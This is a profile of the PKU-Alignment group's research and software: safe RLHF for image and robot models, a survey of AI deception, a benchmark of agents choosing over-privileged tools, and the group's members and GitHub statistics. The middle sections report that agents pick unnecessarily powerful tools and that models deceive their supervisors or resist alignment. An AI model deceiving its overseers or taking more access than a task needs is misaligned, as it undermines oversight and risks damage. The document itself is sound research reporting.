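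Two papers from March 2025 used the limit again. One of them, *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applies the 2023 method to models that read images. A picture can lead a model to give a harmful answer when it would have refused the same request in words. On the group's new dataset, BeaverTails-V, the model Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the prompts without their images and 27.6% with them.

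With the old training procedure's updates to λ, the weight on harm, the model could collapse here, so the group capped λ. In its training run, λ rose quickly to the cap, stayed there while harmful answers became rarer, and eventually fell to zero. The paper reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4o. Across three models and five sets of prompts, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on safety 53% to 85% of the time. The method still limits average cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones, as in the original.

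Earlier the same month, the group had brought the idea back to robots, where it started. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a spoken or written instruction. In a simulated house, the software detects harm directly and penalizes the robot when it gets stuck in a corner, hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see, damages fragile objects nearby, knocks down something precariously placed, or touches dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

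The table gives the average cost in each task, with the success rate in brackets. FLaRe is an earlier training method that rewards only success.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 (82.2%) | 4.8 (75.0%) | 1.9 (86.5%) |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 (91.2%) | 7.5 (91.8%) | 0.4 (92.8%) |
| Find and fetch an object | 43.4 (60.5%) | 18.2 (45.0%) | 8.1 (63.7%) |

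Total safety cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than with FLaRe. The fixed penalty did worse on both measures in every task, and in fetching it improved safety mainly by sacrificing success. This is good evidence for an adjustable multiplier, but robots trained with one still broke the safety rules, most often when fetching, and all the results come from simulation.

*ShieldVLA* (2026), a rival method, has since improved on them. It argues that penalizing expected cost tends to leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. It estimates the region in which the robot can still stay safe. The robot pursues its task inside that region and concentrates on recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

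Safe RLHF-V and SafeVLA were two of the PKU-Alignment Group's four papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The other two, which did not focus on a cost limit, were InterMT, a dataset of preferences about long conversations that mix text and images, and Generative RLHF-V, which combines RLHF with reward models that generate text.

### Deception, culture and agents' tools

In November 2025 the group published *AI Deception*, a survey with no central experiment. It divides deception into three types, based on whether it occurs in a system's outward behaviour, in its internal processes or in the way it pursues goals in its environment. According to the survey, deception requires an incentive, the capability and a triggering situation, and possible remedies are grouped under the same three headings. This scheme borrows from the "fraud triangle", a theory of why people commit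 fraud. A cost model would be of limited use against deception, since it scores the visible answer, which may look harmless even when it is deceptive.

The BeaverTails annotators came from similar backgrounds, which left open the question of whose judgements a model learns. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to this question by addressing the tendency of language models to favour the values of rich Western democracies. Several models propose guidelines in ordinary language and revise them repeatedly. Each model tries to stay consistent with its own values while offering something the others can accept. The process aims for a Nash equilibrium, a concept from the game theory that Yang studied before 2023. Further training on these negotiations reduced the measured distance between cultures by 95.53% in the best case.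 The design can show that the models reach an agreement, but it is harder to establish whether the people they represent would accept it, even with the paper's human studies.

Yang and Juntao Dai also co-wrote *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that choose their own software tools. An agent might use an administrator account to read a file that an ordinary account could open. Its answer would contain nothing offensive, but a mistake made with administrator access could do far more damage. The paper's benchmark, ToolPrivBench, covers eight areas of use and records whether agents pick an unnecessarily powerful tool at the start or switch to one after a temporary failure. Mainstream agents often used such tools, especially after temporary failures. General safety training did not reliably carry over to tool choice, and instructions in the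 prompt helped only a little. Additional training designed for the problem made agents use unnecessarily powerful tools less often without harming performance.

### Use outside the university

The evidence that companies worked with the group is stronger than the evidence that they used its methods in products. Align Anything has co-authors employed by Baichuan, Alibaba's shopping division and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, and Safe RLHF-V has co-authors from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The group also says its work was used in three outside language models: Baichuan2, a model from the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and one from Hong Kong. The two papers are evidence of the group's contacts with Baichuan and Hong Kong, but they do not describe how any of these models was trained. Evidence of how much the group's work was used comes mainly from the group itself.

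Peking University's *Improving Lives with AI, One Question at a Time* (2026), a profile of Boyuan Chen, an undergraduate in the group, states that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has adopted Chen's "security technology". The profile does not identify the technology or explain what the regulator does with it. The regulator's adoption of one tool would not mean that Chinese chatbots use Safe RLHF.

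Peking University also credits Chen and his teammates with a healthcare model that covers more than 6,000 diseases. According to the profile, several hospitals use the model, and it has served patients or staff more than 100,000 times. The profile does not name the hospitals or give figures for accuracy or patient outcomes. The group published a medical version of Aligner in 2025 that may be related to this model, though the university does not connect the two. The university is the only source for both the regulator's adoption and the hospital figures.

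The group also claims international recognition, which is a weaker kind of uptake. Its members report that the United Nations Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board cited the deception survey and that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell praised it. The survey thanks Bengio and Russell for feedback and for supporting research on deception, which is some evidence of their interest but not an endorsement of its conclusions.

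## The core student researchers and the group's open-source work

Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai, Xuehai Pan, Boyuan Chen and Tianyi Qiu did much of the work on the papers and software described so far. Only Ji is recorded as a doctoral student of Yang's. Dai and Pan seem to have had supervisors elsewhere, Chen was an undergraduate, and Qiu has since moved to London. This mix fits the group's description of itself as a "research interest group".

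When no profile names a supervisor, a paper's author list can suggest who it was. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it.

### Five researchers

Ji is the first author of OmniSafe, BeaverTails, the alignment survey, Aligner and several later papers. A mirrored copy of Ji's website, with news up to July 2025, describes earlier research with Gang Pan at Zhejiang University on brain-computer interfaces and brain-inspired computing. Juntao Dai's dblp page confirms the connection with Pan, listing a safe reinforcement learning paper from February 2022 by Ji, Dai, Pan and others. Yang first appears as their co-author that September, on a paper about an algorithm with the same short name, CUP. Ji began a doctorate under Yang in 2023 and by September of that year was a "core member" of the RLHF work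 on Baichuan's models, according to Ji's earlier website. Ji later held a visiting position at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and, in 2025, received an Apple award for young AI researchers. Ji also claims to have worked on MedGuide, a model that helps hospital staff with emergency triage and may be the healthcare model that the university credits to Chen. On 29 December 2025, Peking University's school of intelligence science announced that Ji, still a doctoral student, was one of the university's students of the year.

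Dai also came from Gang Pan's group and kept the connection for longer. Gang Pan is the last author on papers that Dai led in 2023, 2024 and 2025, even those Yang co-wrote. Gang Pan therefore probably supervised Dai's doctorate, though dblp does not record supervisors. Dai's main projects in Beijing were Safe RLHF and SafeSora, a 2024 dataset of human preferences about videos generated from text. The ACL Anthology's page for Juntao Dai includes the papers signed Josef Dai, but dblp lists Josef separately, so its page for Juntao omits Safe RLHF, Dai's best-known paper.

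By 26 April 2025 Dai was a researcher at BAAI's centre for language model safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025). Yang also held a safety post at BAAI. Dai has since appeared in the senior position on several papers, and three from 2026 list Dai last, directly after Yang. One is the cross-cultural negotiation paper. Another, SafeMCP, predicts which software tools would give an AI agent dangerous abilities and keeps the agent from acquiring them. The third, VISA, trains a small model to rewrite the values expressed in a large model's answers without changing the large model, much as Aligner corrects answers.

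Xuehai Pan was the group's main engineer for language models. Pan's own profile, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists degrees in physics and computer science from Peking University, gold medals in physics olympiads, and contributions to widely used software such as PyTorch, the library on which most AI research runs. Pan's GitHub page gives the university's Center on Frontiers of Computing Studies as Pan's affiliation, rather than Yang's institute. Pan's supervisor was probably Yizhou Wang, a Peking University professor. dblp's *Xuehai Pan* lists Wang as last author on Pan's first conference paper, a 2022 test environment for multi-agent learning, and on another paper in 2023. Wang is also second-to-last author of BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, just before Yang. Author order suggests that Wang was the supervisor but doesn't settle it, because Yang was last author of TorchOpt, a software library that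 Pan helped build in 2022. Pan's latest known position, from March 2025, is "final-year" doctoral student, but Pan had used the same words in June 2024, so they are a poor guide to when the doctorate ended.

Chen joined as an undergraduate at Yuanpei College. According to Peking University, he came to the field through reinforcement learning for games and joined Yang's group to find out whether a method that teaches a machine to win could also teach it human values. He was in his fourth year in March 2026, so he had barely started his second when the alignment survey came out in October 2023 with his name third. He may have joined even earlier, because dblp lists the seventh author of BeaverTails as "Boyuan Zhang" in the July 2023 preprint and "Boyuan Chen" in the conference version, which looks like a correction. Chen was second author of Aligner and first author of InterMT and the deception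 survey. He had published nine papers by March 2026, and the university named both him and Ji students of the year for 2025.

Qiu, who also publishes as Tianyi Alex Qiu, moved furthest from the group. Manifund's *Tianyi Alex*, a profile on a charitable funding site, credits him with co-leading the writing of the survey and building ProgressGym. By September 2024 he was an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, online by March 2026, describes him as an AI safety fellow at Anthropic, based in London, and a past member of the PKU team. Neither profile names a supervisor in Beijing. ML Anthology's *Qiu, Tianyi Alex* lists two 2026 conference papers written without the group, one on training models to be truthful when their supervisors are weak and one on auditing models that outsiders can reach only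 through a company's interface. He still had ties to the group in December 2025, when a paper on AI agents that deceive the people they report to listed him, Dai, Ji and Yang among its authors.

Jiayi Zhou, Borong Zhang, Ruiyang Sun, Mickel Liu, Kaile Wang, Donghai Hong and Hantao Lou also appear repeatedly on the group's papers. dblp credits Ji, Dai, Pan, Sun, Liu and Zhang on the company Baichuan's 2023 paper about its Baichuan 2 models. Because that paper describes the company's product, it is better evidence of a role in a commercial model than the group's announcements, but it does not establish that Baichuan used Safe RLHF.

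### From PKU-MARL to PKU-Alignment

The group has published its code under three names on GitHub. The oldest is PKU-MARL (short for multi-agent reinforcement learning). It hosts HARL, a library for training several different agents together, and DexterousHands, a set of simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands. DexterousHands also appears on the front page of Ji's GitHub account, zmsn-2077. SafePO, the collection of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, started under PKU-MARL too. An older reading list, *MARL resources collection*, links to it there, but it is now one of PKU-Alignment's featured projects.

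The second name was OmniSafeAI. Issue records on Ecosyste.ms make it very likely that this account was renamed PKU-Alignment. *GitHub / OmniSafeAI issue stats* and *GitHub / PKU-Alignment issue stats* list the same eight maintainers, five of whom have identical activity counts on both. The old name remains on Hugging Face, where the OmniSafeAI account shows Ji, Pan and Dai in its recent activity. Its only dataset, from April 2023, has 169,000 rows. The dataset's title, "hh-prompts", probably refers to Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, which researchers often shorten to HH.

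PKU-Alignment grew quickly after that. Its GitHub account had 16 public repositories, or project folders, on 15 January 2025, according to an archived copy of its page. It had 23 by the middle of that year and 25 by January 2026, and still had 25 in July 2026. Not every repository was a separate piece of software. One of the 16 was the website for Aligner, and another was a copy of Aligner's code from an account called "cby-pku", probably Chen's own.

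### Who wrote the code for Safe RLHF

The group created the Safe RLHF repository on 15 May 2023. By March 2026, Ecosyste.ms had counted 111 commits (saved changes) to it. Ranking contributors by number of commits gives a very different order from the paper's author list.

| Person | Commits | Place among the paper's eight authors |
|---|---|---|
| Xuehai Pan | 88 | 2nd |
| Ruiyang Sun | 13 | 3rd |
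| Juntao Dai | 9 | 1st |
| Jiaming Ji | 1 | 4th |

Dai's commits appear under the name "Calico". A copy of the OmniSafe project page at Ecosyste.ms links the account calico-1226 to Dai. The other four authors, including Wang and Yang, have no commits.

Pan made 79% of the commits but is not the first author, because author order reflects more than programming. The project also needed people to work out the method, organise the human labelling, run and interpret the experiments, and write the paper, and someone could do all of this without committing anything to the repository. Commits are also a crude measure of programming, since one may correct a comma while another adds a thousand lines, and one person may upload code that several people wrote. Ji's single commit is therefore weak evidence about Ji's share of the project, while Pan's 88 are much better evidence that Pan built and maintained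 most of the public software.

That software has hardly changed since mid-2024. In January 2025 GitHub listed its last update as 13 June 2024, and Ecosyste.ms found no commits in the year to March 2026. GitHub records an upload on 24 November 2025, but it may have gone to a side branch rather than the main code. The maintainers accepted none of the four changes proposed in the year to March 2026, three of which came from a program that automatically suggests newer versions of other software.

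Research code often ends up like this once the paper is out and its main programmer has moved on. The repository still documents what the group did, but the code gets harder to run over time. Safe RLHF requires version 4.28 or later of Transformers, a popular library for language models, and sets no upper limit, so any new release of the library could break it. Users have opened 63 issues, GitHub's term for questions and bug reports, and 45 are labeled "question". Sixteen issues were open in January 2026. Interest has outlasted development. The number of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, rose from 1,394 in January 2025 to 1,593 in March 2026.

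### OmniSafe and Align-Anything

OmniSafe and Align-Anything are toolkits for people who want to run their own experiments rather than repeat one from a paper. They have developed differently because their research fields change at different speeds.

The group opened the OmniSafe repository on 19 November 2022, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe*. By February 2025 it had 189 commits, the most recent made about four months earlier. Here too, the paper's first author, Ji, was not among those who did most of the visible programming. Zhou and Zhang had together proposed 31 of the 57 changes in an early count by Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / OmniSafeAI / omnisafe issue stats*. The library contains established algorithms for a fairly settled field, so it can remain useful for years without much maintenance. Its project page lists six papers from 2023 and 2024 that used it, which is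 modest but concrete evidence of academic use.

Align-Anything, which opened on 14 July 2024, needs regular updates to support the latest models. Ji and colleagues keep an update log, which lists new support every few weeks for models that combine text with images, sound or video. In March 2025 they connected it to vLLM, software that speeds up text generation, and cut one reinforcement learning run from about 150 minutes to 22. They also worked with Huawei's team to adapt it to the company's Ascend chips. From April 2025, students in a Peking University course on language models and alignment used it for their homework.

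Align-Anything grew from 434 stars on 15 January 2025 to 3,601 by May. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / align-anything* shows 970 stars later in January, 236 of them from a single week. During those months, the group added a training method used for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that had just drawn worldwide attention, and MiniCPM-o's developers recommended the toolkit on the project page for their model, which is also Chinese. Either could have brought in users, but the star counts can't show how much each contributed.

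The next table compares the archived copy of PKU-Alignment's page from January 2025 with a copy from January 2026. The last column gives the latest update as of January 2026.

| Project | Stars, January 2025 | Stars, January 2026 | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align-Anything | 434 | 4,631 | 27 November 2025 |
| Safe RLHF | 1,394 | 1,582 | 24 November 2025 |
| OmniSafe | 969 | about 1,100 | March 2025 or earlier |
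| Safety-Gymnasium | 416 | 538 | 4 December 2025 |
| *Language Models Resist Alignment* | 6 | 41 | 11 June 2025 |
| ProgressGym | 19 | 25 | 30 March 2025 |

Stars are a poor measure of scientific importance, as the group's prize-winning paper (fifth row) shows. People star tools they expect to use, and few need to repeat an experiment on elasticity. Update dates can also mislead, as in the entry for Safe RLHF.

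The group's two most recently updated projects in January 2026 were SafeVLA and VLA-Arena, a new benchmark for models that control robots. Both had changed within the previous week or so, which suggests that the group had shifted its programming back to robots, as it had already done with its research.

### Code, data and model weights

A typical release has up to three parts. The code goes on GitHub, and the training data and model weights (the numbers set during training) go on Hugging Face. Others can check the data for bad labels or use it to train their own models. They can also use the weights to test the finished model without retraining it, as the InferenceGuard researchers did with Beaver-v3.

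Some of the group's repositories seem to hold little or no code. In January 2026, GitHub detected no programming language in the repository for SAE-V, a 2025 paper on interpreting models that handle images, or in MM-DeceptionBench, a repository last updated in September 2025.

The group's slogan is "Loves Sharing and Open-Source", but its licences vary by project. Safe RLHF, OmniSafe, Safety-Gymnasium, Align-Anything and VLA-Arena use Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the required notices. ProgressGym uses the similar MIT licence. GitHub showed no licence for SafeSora in January 2025, for *AI Alignment* in July 2025, or for SafeVLA, SAE-V and *Language Models Resist Alignment* in January 2026. Without a licence, people can read the code but have no clear permission to build on it. GitHub can miss licence terms kept in an unusual place, so researchers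 who want to reuse one of these projects may need to check the files or ask the group. A code licence also does not automatically cover data or weights, and models derived from Meta's Llama carry Meta's conditions as well.

On Hugging Face, PKU-Alignment had 51 models and 18 datasets in a copy of the page that probably dates from mid-2024. The main PKU-SafeRLHF dataset had 157,000 downloads, while a version with the same answers arranged for judging one at a time had 21. The ten most recent models, all from ProgressGym, had one to four downloads each, though the group had probably just uploaded them. Ji's website put total downloads of PKU-SafeRLHF above 800,000 by July 2025. One person can account for many downloads, because a script that fetches the data for every training run adds one each time.

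Outsiders use the software much more than they help write it. Of the 176 proposed changes to PKU-Alignment's projects that Ecosyste.ms had recorded by May 2024, only 20 came from people who were neither members nor invited collaborators. Maintenance therefore depends on students, who graduate or move to new papers. The OmniSafe and Align-Anything teams promise on their project pages to reply to any question within two or three working days. Issues took an average of 29 days to close across the projects that Ecosyste.ms tracked, so many users waited weeks for a solution even if the first reply came quickly.
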